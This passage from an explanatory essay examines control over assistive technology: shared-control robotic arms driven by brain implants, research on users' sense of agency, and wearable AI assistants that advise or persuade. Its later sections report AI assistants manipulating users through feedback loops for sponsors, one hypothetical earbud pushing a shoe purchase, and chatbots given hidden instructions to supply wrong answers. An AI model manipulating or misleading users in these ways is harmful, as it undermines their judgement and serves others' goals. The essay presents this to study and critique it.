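2. **Infer the goal.** A camera above the arm recognizes objects from a stored library. When the user steers the hand into a cone-shaped region around an object, the software assumes that she wants to grasp it.
3. **Blend.** The software combines her command with its own command for reaching a good grasping position.
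4. **Act.** The arm carries out the combined command.
5. **Return feedback.** The user watches the arm and adjusts. She cannot feel what it touches.

Much of the noise enters at the first step. Downey and colleagues modelled each recording channel with the equation:

f = b₀ + bₓvₓ + b_y v_y + b_z v_z + b_g v_g

Here f is the square root of the channel's firing rate, vₓ, v_y and v_z are the hand's velocities in three directions, and v_g is the speed at which it opens or closes. The b values measure how strongly the channel responds to each of these. The software first estimates the b values while the user watches the arm move by itself and tries to move along with it. It can then use the firing rates in all the channels to infer the movement she probably intends.

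The estimate is rough because the electrodes record from few cells and their signals deteriorate over months and years. The relation between the cells' firing and movement also changes when the hand is near an object, so decoding can become less reliable just when a grasp needs the most precision.

Prosthetic hands that read muscle signals have a similar difficulty. *Hand Grasp Pose Prediction Based on Motion Prior Field* explains that signals from the remaining part of the arm are not enough to control several fingers and a wrist, so many designers attach a camera to the hand and let software shape the grip before the hand touches the object. *A Semi-Autonomous Hierarchical Control Framework for Prosthetic Hands* divides the work differently at each stage. Software first estimates the intended movement, partly from how the user coordinates hand and eye. The user's muscle signals and the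 hand's sensors then jointly set the force of the grip.

A missing sense of touch may affect the feeling of control as well as grasping. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* that people who have lost sensation may feel less agency, and that assistive devices should therefore provide some artificial sensation.

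### The wrong cup

Engineers call the third step shared control. Its simplest form is a weighted average:

u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's, u is the command that the arm carries out, and a is the human's share, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a woman has tea on her left and coffee on her right, with the robotic hand between them. She wants the tea and commands the hand to move left at 10 cm per second. The software wrongly infers that she wants the coffee and commands the hand to move right at the same speed. If movement to the right is positive, her command h is −10, the software's command m is +10, and u = 10 − 20a.

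| Her share, a | Combined command, u | What the hand does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 cm/s | Moves towards the tea at full speed |
| 0.8 | −6 cm/s | Moves towards the tea more slowly |
| 0.5 | 0 cm/s | Stays where it is |
| 0.3 | +4 cm/s | Moves towards the coffee |
| 0.001 | +9.98 cm/s | Moves towards the coffee at almost full speed |

If the two commands are equally strong, she can correct the error only if her share is above one half. More generally, her share must exceed the machine's speed divided by the sum of the two speeds. If the decoder picks up only half of her intended speed, h falls to −5 and she needs a share of more than 10/15, or about 0.67. A user with a weak signal, who most needs the machine's help, therefore also needs a larger share to overrule it.

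The table assumes that the software keeps the same goal. If it treated her push to the left as evidence that she wanted the tea, m would change sign and both commands would point to the tea. She could then correct the error even with a share of 0.3, though the hand would keep moving towards the coffee until the software changed its estimate.

Downey and colleagues used the same averaging rule but let the user's share fall as the hand approached an object. Outside the cone, the share was 1. Inside it, the share was:

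a = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 11.6D))

D is the distance to the best grasping position, scaled so that it is 1 at the far end of the cone and 0 at the grasp. The formula gives the user a share of 0.99 at the far end, 0.25 halfway along and 0.001 at the grasp. Her share drops below one half when D is about 0.6, which is roughly 15 cm from the grasp in a cone 25 cm long. If the hand has entered the cone around the coffee and the two commands are equally strong, she has to turn the hand back before that point.

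After that point, she can still refuse to pick up the coffee, because the robotic hand does not close until she commands it to, but she may find it hard to move on to the tea. Downey and colleagues report that steering out of the cone at any point restores full control, and that one participant steered away from an object after the software had mistaken it for his target. The formula suggests that steering out is much easier early in the approach.

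Some earlier systems gave their users less chance to intervene. Downey and colleagues describe one in which the user steered the arm towards an object, then the software took over completely and the user could not abort the grasp. In another, a mental command triggered each stage of a fixed drinking routine.

Natividad and Yeow (2026) propose in *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics* that wearers should be able to understand, shape, consent to and override a robot's assistance. They write mainly about soft suits and gloves, but the requirement also makes sense for a prosthetic arm. The cup example shows why a designer who claims to provide an override should also state how strong a signal it needs and how late in the movement it still works.

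### What the help adds

Downey and colleagues asked both participants to pick up cubes of different sizes and place them on a box. They randomized the order of trials with and without help, and did not tell participants which was which.

| Measure | First participant, with help | Without help | Second participant, with help | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes moved successfully | 78% | 22% | 46% | 0% |
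| Average difficulty, from 1 to 10 | 4.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

In the first participant's successful trials, the hand travelled a median of 2.44 metres with the software's help and 5.00 metres without it. Most of the reduction came before the first grasp, when the software steadied the hand. The software contributed during only about half of an average successful trial, and the user had full control for the rest.

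These results do not show whether the arm followed the participant's intention, because there was only one cube to pick up. So the second participant also did a task with two identical cubes 10 cm apart. The experimenters told him which one to lift but did not give the software this information. He lifted the correct cube in 22 of 24 trials with help and 11 of 24 without.

This is close to the test of actual control that the timed muscle stimulator failed. The cubes were the same and only his intention changed. With help, the outcome matched his intention twice as often, so he had more control over the outcome even though he had less influence over the hand's path near the cube.

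He also failed in different ways with help. Without it, he knocked the target out of reach eight times and ran out of time five times, but never lifted the wrong cube. With help, he failed only twice, once by knocking the target away and once by lifting the wrong cube. One such error does not establish a pattern, and Downey and colleagues do not say what caused it. But software that has inferred the wrong goal can lift the wrong object securely, which a clumsy hand would rarely do without help.

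Work on other devices also suggests that users can do more with assistance than with a noisy signal alone. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that AI "copilots" improved cursor control with a BCI that reads brain activity through the scalp. A copilot also enabled a participant with paralysis to move blocks with a robotic arm, which he could not do without it. A University of Utah team fitted a commercial bionic hand with fingertip sensors so that software could adjust the fingers to an object while the user controlled the grip through muscle signals. The team reported more secure grasps with less mental effort. Thomas, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Haptic shared control improves neural efficiency during myoelectric prosthesis use*, also report that sharing control of a muscle-driven prosthesis improved users' neural efficiency.

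Downey and colleagues' participants noticed when the assistance was active but never complained that it interfered. The researchers had designed it to avoid such complaints, because users of some other systems had become frustrated when the machine was obviously in control. They did not measure participants' sense of agency.

### Feeling in control of a random cursor

Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people judge their control over a device mostly by what they see, rather than by how well it reads their brains. They may therefore not notice when software takes over.

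Fifteen people imagined clasping the left or right hand to move a cursor left or right, while EEG electrodes recorded their brain activity. Only those who learned to do this reasonably well took part in the main experiments. On each trial, an arrow showed participants which way to move the cursor, and afterwards they answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt in control of it.

In the first experiment, with eight people, the software sometimes delayed the cursor's response by up to 3.75 seconds or reversed its direction. Participants felt in control on 84% of trials without either change and 58% with the longest delay. When the direction was reversed, the figure was 20% to 34%, whatever the delay. The decoder read their imagined movements equally well in all conditions, at around 77% accuracy, so a change in their brain control cannot explain the difference. In the second experiment,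 with seven other people, delays of up to a second made no significant difference. People usually notice much shorter delays in their own movements.

As the comparator model predicts, long delays and reversals in the cursor's movement weakened participants' sense of agency. But the decoder sometimes misread the movement a participant imagined, and reversing the cursor then moved it in the intended direction. In these cases, a larger mismatch between the decoded brain signal and the cursor's movement was associated with a stronger sense of agency. Participants seem to have compared the cursor's movement with their goal, much as the players of Wen's dot game did when the computer discarded their mistakes.

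Evans and colleagues also included trials in which the cursor moved at random, with no connection to brain activity. Participants still said they felt in control on an average of 39% of these trials, though individuals varied widely. They were more likely to say yes the more time the cursor happened to spend moving in the required direction, and were equally likely to say yes or no when it did so 65% of the time. When brain activity controlled the cursor, this figure was between 62% and 68%. Once the researchers had accounted for what participants saw, the decoder's accuracy explained only 0.07% of the remaining variation in their answers.

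A person can feel in control of a cursor for a few seconds without controlling it, if the result is close enough to what she wanted. *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand* reported something similar. Average agency scores were 1.59 when the hand's movements matched the participant's brain activity, 0.78 with sham feedback and −0.35 when the movements conflicted with it. The difference between genuine and sham feedback was not statistically significant.

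### When accuracy does affect the feeling

A later experiment appears to contradict this. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) trained people to make a robotic hand press a key by imagining moving their own right hand. After each press, participants rated from 0 to 10 how far the hand had moved according to their will. The researchers never told them how accurate the decoder was, but those with a more accurate decoder reported more control, both among the 27 people analysed in the first study and among 30 others in the second.

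The two findings are compatible. The robotic hand moved when the decoder detected an imagined movement, so people with a better decoder more often saw the hand move when they meant it to. Evans and colleagues separated what people saw from what the decoder detected, and people's feeling of control then depended on what they saw. A user's feeling of control can therefore be a fairly good guide to her actual control when the device shows its errors, but a poor guide once software has corrected them.

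Caspar and colleagues also measured binding by asking participants to estimate the delay between each key press and a tone. In the first study, participants' average estimates did not differ significantly between the robotic hand and their own hand. Caspar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people can feel agency without bodily sensations from the movement.

But the average combines two opposite differences. When the tone came after 100 ms, people estimated the delay as 210 ms with their own hand and 290 ms with the robotic hand. When it came after 700 ms, they estimated 624 ms with their own hand and 541 ms with the robotic hand. Their estimates with the robotic hand were closer to the middle of the range, as they would be if people were less sure and guessed more. They always used the robotic hand second and reported much more mental fatigue afterwards, so tiredness could have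 contributed. Neither study included an involuntary movement for comparison, and Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about how much agency people felt.

In the second study, participants practised on two days. Average decoder accuracy rose from 59.5% to 61.7%, where guessing would give 50%, but participants did not report more control. Those who felt more in control also felt more strongly that the robotic hand belonged to them, so feeling in control may be part of what makes an artificial hand feel like one's own. The skin interface, by contrast, felt much more like part of the body without a matching gain in reported control.

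### When the user's own hand moves

In those experiments, people controlled an object outside the body, but in 2022 Serino and colleagues studied a man with tetraplegia whose BCI moved his own hand. Electrodes in his motor cortex detected which of four movements he was attempting, such as closing the hand or bending the thumb, and a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his forearm muscles to produce that movement. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment and analyses its data further.

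The experimenters hid the man's real hand behind a virtual one and varied their movements independently. When he tried to close his hand, the sleeve might open it while the virtual hand closed, or the reverse. Asked whether he had generated the movement, he consistently said yes when both hands made the movement the decoder had detected, and no when both made the opposite one. When only one hand matched, his answers varied, and which hand matched made almost no difference.

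Vision therefore did not dominate his judgement as it had with the cursor. The reason is unclear because there was only one participant. He was an expert user with an implant, and he could compare the picture with his own moving hand, whereas Evans and colleagues' participants could judge the cursor only by looking at it.

Bertoni and colleagues looked for something else that could explain his mixed answers. They found that his answers depended on the timing of a rhythm in his motor cortex, which rose and fell about eight times a second. He was more likely to say that he had made the movement if his hand began to move about a quarter of a second after the rhythm had reached a particular phase. The strength of the rhythm made no significant difference.

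Bertoni and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 30 healthy people who rated their agency over a virtual hand. To remove variation caused by the decoder, they included sham trials, two thirds of the total, in which the hand closed regardless of the person's brain activity. Participants did not know about the shams. Their ratings still varied with the phase of a similar rhythm just before the movement, both in the motor cortex and in a neighbouring area that helps prepare actions. The phase associated with higher ratings was also associated with stronger connections to other parts of the brain after the movement. The researchers suggest that the phase affects how well the brain compares an intention with its result.

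The evidence is correlational, since nobody changed the rhythm to see whether the feeling changed. But it suggests that a device can feel more like the user's own at one time than another, even when it performs identically. If the link proves causal, a BCI that already records this rhythm could time its movements to the favourable phase. Users might then report more agency without having more influence over what the device does.

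### A forearm that reaches by itself

The speed of an autonomous movement can also change how much it feels like one's own. *Movement speed of an autonomous prosthetic limb shapes embodiment* (Hapuarachchi, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) tested this in virtual reality with 19 male students. Each wore a brace that kept the left arm straight and saw a virtual body with a robotic left forearm. They moved the upper arm towards a target, and once the elbow was close enough, the forearm bent towards the target by itself. The bend took between 125 ms and 4 seconds, depending on the condition.

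Participants rated their agency and ownership highest when the movement took one second. Ratings at one second and at half a second were significantly higher than at the fastest or slowest speed. People in an earlier study chose a time close to one second for natural reaching movements, so the forearm may have felt most like the participants' own when it moved at a human speed. The fastest movement also caused the most discomfort. When the forearm was slow, participants moved the upper arm more slowly too, which suggests that they were adapting to the machine.

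The software started the forearm's movement by the same rule and guided it along the same kind of path in every condition. Participants could still adjust the fingertip's position by moving the upper arm, and they had longer to do so when the forearm moved more slowly. Their sense of agency was about as low when the movement took 4 seconds, which gave them ample time to make corrections, as when it took 125 ms and ended before they could react. A designer who chose the speed with the highest ratings would therefore give users less time to intervene than a slower speed would.

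That might be a reasonable choice for a natural-looking reach. But the students always saw a single target and knew where the arm was going. The experiment did not include trials in which the forearm reached for the wrong object, when the extra time would matter most.

At the 2025 conference on Human-Robot Interaction, Collier, Narayan and Admoni reported a similar conflict in a study of shared control with an assistive robotic arm that people neither wore nor connected to their brains. Giving the robot more autonomy improved performance but reduced people's sense of agency. This resembles the result with the mouse cursor that the computer pulled towards a target, and suggests that sharing control can weaken the sense of agency wherever the device is. None of these studies tested the same assistance in both a worn arm and an external one, so they cannot show whether wearing the arm makes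 the loss larger or smaller.

### Achieving more while controlling less of each movement

The best argument for assistance is that people care about getting the cup and seldom about the path their hand takes. Even with a healthy arm, nobody chooses the angle of every joint or the force of every muscle. The nervous system handles these details, and people do not usually feel less in control because of it. A woman who drinks her tea when she wants to, with software guiding the last 15 cm of the reach, has more control over her life than if she steers every centimetre herself and knocks the cup over. She may otherwise have to ask someone else to lift it. Downey and colleagues cite surveys in which people with tetraplegia considered it very important to be able to use a brain-computer interface independently.

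*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with paralysis and severely impaired speech caused by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Over nearly two years, he used an implanted BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. It turned his attempted speech into text at an average of 56 words a minute and let him control a computer cursor. He used it to talk with family and friends and kept a full-time job. He marked 92% of about 183,000 sentences as at least mostly correct, and more than 14,000 were wrong or unmarked. It would be odd to count those errors as a loss of control, because he would have said far less without the BCI.

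The comparison with a healthy arm is limited, though, because a person with one can take charge of the details when they matter. She can slow down to avoid a spill, or push a cup aside with the back of her hand. Downey and colleagues' software treated a hand near a known object as trying to grasp it. The researchers point out that a user who wanted to push the object might need a way to switch the assistance off. Their success rates did not measure this problem, because every task involved picking something up.

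The main argument against assistance is that it hides errors. When software straightens a crooked reach, the user sees a good reach and may conclude that she made it. *Mine Works Better*, a study of brain-computer interfaces in virtual reality, describes earlier experiments in which researchers made the feedback better than participants' brain signals warranted. In one, people rated their agency over a robot at 3.1 out of 7 when it responded correctly 80% of the time, and at 4.6 when sham successes raised the rate to 90%.

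In another of these experiments, flattering feedback helped people who had been controlling the BCI poorly, but skilled users got worse. One explanation is that struggling users need encouragement to find a strategy that works, while skilled users need accurate information about their mistakes to maintain theirs.

Hidden corrections can also mask a decline in the device. Downey and colleagues' first participant could once control up to ten movements of the robotic arm. After 31 months, her electrodes recorded so much less that she could control only four, and not reliably. Shared control compensated for the loss, which was valuable to her. But if software gradually took over more of each reach, a home user might not realize how far her own signals had deteriorated until she tried to pick up an object that was not in the software's library.

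The case for a net gain is therefore strongest when a person could do little without help, as with Downey and colleagues' second participant, who failed every unassisted attempt to move a cube onto the box. It is weaker for a skilled user of a prosthetic hand, who has less to gain and could lose some of her skill. In both cases, it matters which errors the software hides. Smoothing out a tremor as the user reaches for the right cup seems harmless, as long as she can find out how much help she is getting. A smooth reach for the wrong cup is worse than a clumsy one because the hand arrives sooner, leaving her less time to object.

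Designers could limit both problems by turning off the AI's help for a few movements each week and showing the user the difference. They could also test the device by asking the user to switch from one cup to another partway through a reach, and measuring how late she can switch and still reach the second cup. Downey and colleagues' two-cube task was close to this test, but the participant knew his target before the hand moved.

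## Can people keep control of their judgement when AI speaks in the ear or labels what they see?

Someone whose robotic hand reaches for the wrong cup can see the mistake, because she already knows which cup she wants. When an AI assistant speaks in her ear or labels what she sees, she may not have formed a view yet, so she has less to check its advice against.

People who take advice because it gives them a good reason are still in control of their judgement, provided a bad reason would not have persuaded them just as well. Experimenters can test this by varying the quality of the advice while keeping a person's aim the same. In the largest experiments of this kind, people accepted a great deal of bad advice, but they received it on ordinary screens. It is not yet known whether they would judge worse if the same advice came from an earbud or glasses.

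### Rosenberg's argument about tools and prosthetics

Louis Rosenberg is a pioneer of augmented reality, which adds computer images to a person's view of the world, and chief scientist at the company Unanimous AI. In an article for VentureBeat, he argues that worn AI will be less like a tool and more like a prosthetic for the mind. His argument has six steps:

1. A tool takes in what a person does and amplifies it. A bicycle makes the rider faster, but the rider still steers.
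2. A worn assistant takes in much more, including what the wearer sees, hears and does, without her having to say a word.
3. Its output is advice, which can immediately influence what she thinks.
4. It can sense how she reacts and adjust what it says next, so she is now inside a feedback loop.
5. A company can give the assistant an "influence objective", such as a purchase or an opinion, and the assistant can learn which tactics work on her.
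6. Because the same voice also helps her all day, she will probably trust it too much and may not notice when it stops helping and starts selling.

Rosenberg concludes that nobody will be sure whether the wearer, the AI or the company that deployed it is in control. His paper *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes manipulation as a loop of four operations: influence the person, detect the reaction, adjust the tactics and repeat. For example, an earbud might tell a man passing a shoe shop that his running shoes look worn. He mutters that he can't afford new ones, so it mentions a discount. When he slows down by the window, it adds that the discount ends today.

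A feedback loop can also help the person inside it. A running coach in the ear could monitor a woman's pace, speak, and adjust to her response, all to help her reach a time she had chosen. The danger depends on who sets the goal. Rosenberg (2026) accepts something like this in a later essay. He would forbid conversational AI from using closed feedback loops to talk people into anything they have not explicitly asked for help with. Even when people ask, he would allow such loops only for medical, health and educational uses, with people opting in case by case. He also wants AI agents to disclose when they speak for a sponsor, though he would prefer a complete ban on conversational advertising.

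### The same loop on a phone

Rosenberg acknowledges that companies already use computing devices of every kind to deliver targeted influence for paying sponsors. A social media feed shows someone a video, measures how long she watches and uses that to choose the next one. The feed performs all four of his operations, though more crudely than a conversation does. He compares older targeting to buckshot and conversational AI to heat-seeking missiles. But people can also talk to a chatbot on a phone, so this comparison is between feeds and chatbots, and we can learn little from it about wearing a device.

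There is good evidence that conversation makes AI more persuasive, even on a screen. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that chatting with an AI changed UK adults' political views more than reading a fixed AI-written message did, by 41% (2.9 percentage points) with GPT-4o and 52% (3.6 points) with GPT-4.5. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, so some of the difference could come from people spending longer on the arguments.

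Sponsors can also benefit when no wearable is involved. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose a book under one of five conditions. The share who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1%. Random choice among the five books on offer would have produced 20%.

The loop that worries Rosenberg can therefore occur without a wearable device, so his case for treating wearables differently has to rest on what they add to the loop.

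### What wearing adds

A worn assistant can speak at the moment of a decision. Phones also send notifications, but their owners can leave them in a pocket, whereas an earbud is already in place. In The Signal, the philosopher Matthew Brophy describes the case of David Jiang, who runs the smart-glasses maker Viture. Jiang used to shout criticism at his ten-year-old son during tennis tournaments. His company's glasses detected the habit and, without being asked, sent him a message telling him to stop and show support. Jiang considers this a success, and the advice probably served a wish he already had to be a good father.

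Glasses and earbuds also share more of what the wearer sees and hears. Eadicicco notes that technology companies used to learn about people mainly from their searches, purchases, locations and fitness data. A device that hears conversations can also use what people say to each other. Such devices can be very convenient. On a trip to Lisbon, Eadicicco asked Meta's glasses about a monastery and got an answer almost instantly without taking out her phone.

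But the wristband's software also inferred, without being asked, that moving house was making her anxious, which was wrong. It had picked up her words at a game night with friends, but she read the inference later in an app, when she had time to think about it and reject it. If an earbud had told her during the game that she sounded anxious, she would have had to judge the claim while talking to her friends. A less confident person might have wondered whether the software had detected something they had missed.

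Amazon lets users mark such insights as inaccurate. This can improve later advice, but users can correct only the mistakes they recognize. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, recommends letting users see which cue led the software to intervene and letting them switch off that kind of inference. With that control, Eadicicco could have kept the reminder to book movers and stopped the guesses about her feelings.

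The wearer and the people around her can also find it harder to notice that software is involved. *SocialMind* (2024) describes a system that analyses speech and body language during a live conversation and displays suggestions on augmented-reality glasses. It uses glasses rather than a phone or watch partly so that the wearer can maintain eye contact. This makes the help less disruptive but removes a sign that she is consulting something. Having to stop and look down at a phone reminds a person that her next idea may come from the software.

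The same interruption gives her time to think. Brophy points out that glasses from Even Realities can display suggested answers while a colleague is still talking. The wearer might read one out before she has decided what she thinks. This seems a plausible way to lose control of a judgement, but experiments can test whether people accept more bad advice when they have less time.

### How readily people accept a wrong answer

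In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still reasoning about the rest.

Participants answered seven questions designed to suggest a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants had a chat window with an assistant based on GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

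In the first study, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. Those with the assistant consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. In the second study, some people had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some people earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

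| Study and condition | Correct without assistant | Correct when assistant was right | Correct when assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Second study, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* |
| Second study, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* |
| Third study, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third study, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

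*Only people who used the assistant at least twice. The other figures include questions on which people did not open the chat.

These studies come close to directly testing control over judgement. All participants were trying to answer correctly, but in the first study, changing the assistant's answer from right to wrong reduced their accuracy by almost 40 percentage points.

The rate at which people followed wrong answers overstates the assistant's influence, though, because many would have given the same tempting answer without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If all of that drop came from questions where people opened the chat, wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those questions by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

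"Surrender" may not be the right word, because Shaw and Nave measured whether people adopted an answer, not how carefully they considered it. Someone who read the explanation and found it convincing would look the same as someone who copied the answer without thinking. Trusting a chatbot with a maths puzzle may also be sensible, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The results on confidence are more worrying. In the first study, people with access to the assistant rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. In the third study, people were about equally confident whether the assistant had been right or wrong, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had accepted a mistake.

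People with a 30-second limit were less accurate overall, but they followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 74.6% without a limit. The argument about lost pauses would predict a higher rate with the time limit. However, 30 seconds is much longer than a pause in a conversation, so advice through an earbud could have a different effect.

People given payment and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% for people given neither. But they also answered much better without the assistant, so access to one that gave wrong answers still lowered their scores by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the other group. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their results cannot show which helped. Someone wearing an earbud seldom gets either, and may never learn that a name or statistic it gave her was wrong.

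### From laptops to glasses

Shaw and Nave's participants used desktop or laptop computers and opened the chat themselves. Brophy applies the findings to smart glasses, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents them as important for managers. Both concerns are reasonable, but Shaw and Nave didn't test either.

Studies of an assistant that waits to be asked could underestimate the influence of one that speaks unprompted. In the second study, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between questions the assistant would have answered correctly and those it would have answered wrongly. An earbud that spoke unprompted would have given them its answer anyway. But people who prefer to think for themselves might also be quicker to reject unrequested advice. In the first study, people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the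 assistant less and did better when it was wrong.

### Persuasion in text and in the ear

An assistant can also influence opinions, which questions with one right answer don't test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four online experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. The AI systems changed people's views by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had researched the issues and could win cash prizes.

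The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote replies averaging 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

This makes the result hard to extend to earbuds. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, an earbud would need almost two minutes to read out an average reply from the AI. The headset assistant described at the start gives one to three words at a time. An assistant in the ear may therefore lose the feature that made the AI so persuasive in text, though glasses that display text might keep more of it. Hackenburg and colleagues say that spoken and face-to-face conversations need separate study.

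Wearing an AI assistant could instead matter because it makes repeated conversations easier. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after one AI conversation, its average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assistant worn every day would have many opportunities to renew that effect. But nobody knows whether repeated conversations would add up or whether people would learn to ignore them.

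People may have changed their opinions because they heard good arguments they had not considered, so not all of these changes count as a loss of control. But they responded to weak support almost as readily as to strong support, which does suggest a loss. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up. If people cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones on a screen, where they can reread them, there is little reason to expect them to do better with speech they hear only once.

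In the last experiment, which measured behaviour, people who had chatted with an AI donated an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had chatted with professional canvassers. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The canvassers had to type, which may have made them less persuasive than in their usual work.

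### What researchers have measured on worn devices

Evidence about worn devices that help people think is much weaker. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) searched two decades of research on human-computer interaction for studies of the sense of agency in cognitive augmentation, meaning the use of technology on or near the body to improve abilities such as memory and reasoning. None of the 434 articles they screened met their original criteria, so they widened the search to related subjects, including muscle stimulation and virtual reality, and included 27 articles.

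Most of those studies relied on questionnaires or interviews. Villa and colleagues classify only two as using objective measures of agency: the binding experiments with skin taps and assisted mouse movements, and a study of augmented reality that recorded brain activity. One of the studies closest to cognitive augmentation tested a hat that detects drowsiness and uses sound and electrical stimulation to help the wearer fall asleep, which is quite different from helping someone form an opinion. Its users reported a strong sense of agency but felt disconnected from the system, partly because they did not understand what it was doing.

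Villa and colleagues reanalysed EEG recordings from 27 people who played a card game on a desktop computer. Before one round, the experimenters falsely told participants that a system would monitor their brains and play inaudible sounds to improve their performance. Brain activity in two frequency bands differed between the rounds with and without the supposed help. Villa and colleagues interpret this as a reduced sense of agency when people believed that AI was assisting them.

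The interpretation is doubtful. The results show more activity in both bands with the supposed assistance, but parts of the discussion describe a decrease. Participants also did not rate their sense of agency, so the researchers could not check whether the brain signal reflected it. Attention or excitement about the supposed technology could also have caused the difference.

In an early experiment in 2020, Valdemar Danry and colleagues used a worn assistant to influence reasoning. MIT Media Lab's prototype, *Wearable Reasoner*, told its wearer whether an argument included supporting evidence. Participants listened to claims about divisive social issues and rated how much they agreed, how reasonable each claim was, and how willing they would be to donate to an organization that supported it. Only some participants received an explanation of the device's verdict. They tended to agree more with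 claims that included evidence than with those that did not, and found the claims with evidence more reasonable.

This result is encouraging because the device drew attention to the quality of the arguments without giving a conclusion. But it checked whether a speaker had offered evidence, not whether the evidence was true, so a false claim with a made-up statistic could have passed. The experiment compared two kinds of feedback on the same device, so it cannot show whether wearing the device made any difference.

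None of these studies gave people the same advice on a worn and an unworn device, and there may be no published study that has. The comparison between the headset and the web page comes closest, but the two assistants used different models, and only the one on the headset spoke unprompted. For now, it is only a prediction that people give up their judgement more easily when advice comes from an earbud than when it comes from a phone.

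### Who gains control from a worn assistant

The comparison with an unaided person also changes when that person cannot get the information without help. A blind man who asks his glasses to read the sign on a door can choose where to go without finding a stranger to ask. Someone with memory loss can check what her daughter said that morning. Brophy, otherwise very critical of smart glasses, accepts that memory support could be enormously valuable to people with cognitive difficulties. He mentions glasses from MemoMind that search past conversations and remind wearers what they meant to do. For these users, relying on a device may replace a greater dependence on other people, much as shared control let a paralysed man pick up the block he wanted.

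There is less evidence for this argument than its appeal suggests. In interviews described by Villa and colleagues, long-term users of a head-mounted aid for low vision varied in how much they valued the device and how willing they were to experiment with it, depending on how much agency they felt in their lives overall. The interviews did not measure whether the device increased their control. The argument also depends on people choosing the device for themselves, and a worker may not have that choice if an employer requires it.

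The people who gain most from these devices may be the least able to check them for mistakes. A blind man cannot see that his glasses have misread a room number, and a woman with memory loss may accept a false reminder as automatically as Otto trusted his notebook. This is a reason for devices to make their uncertainty obvious. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* suggests that an ambiguous object may require another look, while an action on a connected device may require explicit permission. Glasses that say "probably room 12, please move closer" give the wearer a better chance of finding the right room than glasses that announce the wrong number without any warning.

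### Requests, sources and questions

Designers can preserve some of the wearer's control by having the assistant wait until she asks for help. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* describes SpeechLess, a system that uses its memory of places to interpret very short spoken requests. A wearer could say "her name?" and the software would work out whom she meant. She would get most of the convenience of an unprompted assistant and still decide when she needed help.

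An assistant that speaks only when asked fails when the wearer does not know there is something to ask. A person with memory loss, for example, may not realize that she has already taken her medicine. She could give the assistant permission in advance to remind her about medicine and appointments unprompted, but not to offer opinions about her family. She could also silence it with a physical button. Villa and colleagues cite research in which hardware controls improved people's agency over voice assistants.

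Showing sources also helps if people use them to check the advice. Glasses can display a source more easily than an earbud can read one out. But explanations can make bad advice more convincing. Shaw and Nave's assistant explained its wrong answers, and people accepted most of them.

An assistant could instead ask a question that helps the wearer find her own mistake. If she thinks the ball costs ten cents, the assistant could ask what the bat and ball would cost together. The bat would cost $1.10, so the total would be $1.20 and she would see the problem. This is slower than hearing "five cents", and even a question can steer her by directing her attention. But she can check the reasoning herself, and she may be able to solve the next puzzle without help.

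*From Seeing to Acting* adds that dismissing advice, overriding it, undoing its effects and disabling unprompted help are different controls. Which ones a wearer needs depends on whether the system gives information, tells the wearer what to do or triggers an action. A wearer who hears an unfamiliar name may only need it repeated, but one whose glasses have sent a message needs a way to undo it. Designers should also avoid treating acceptance as proof that the advice was useful, because the acceptance rate will also go up if people surrender their judgement.

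### An experiment on wearing itself
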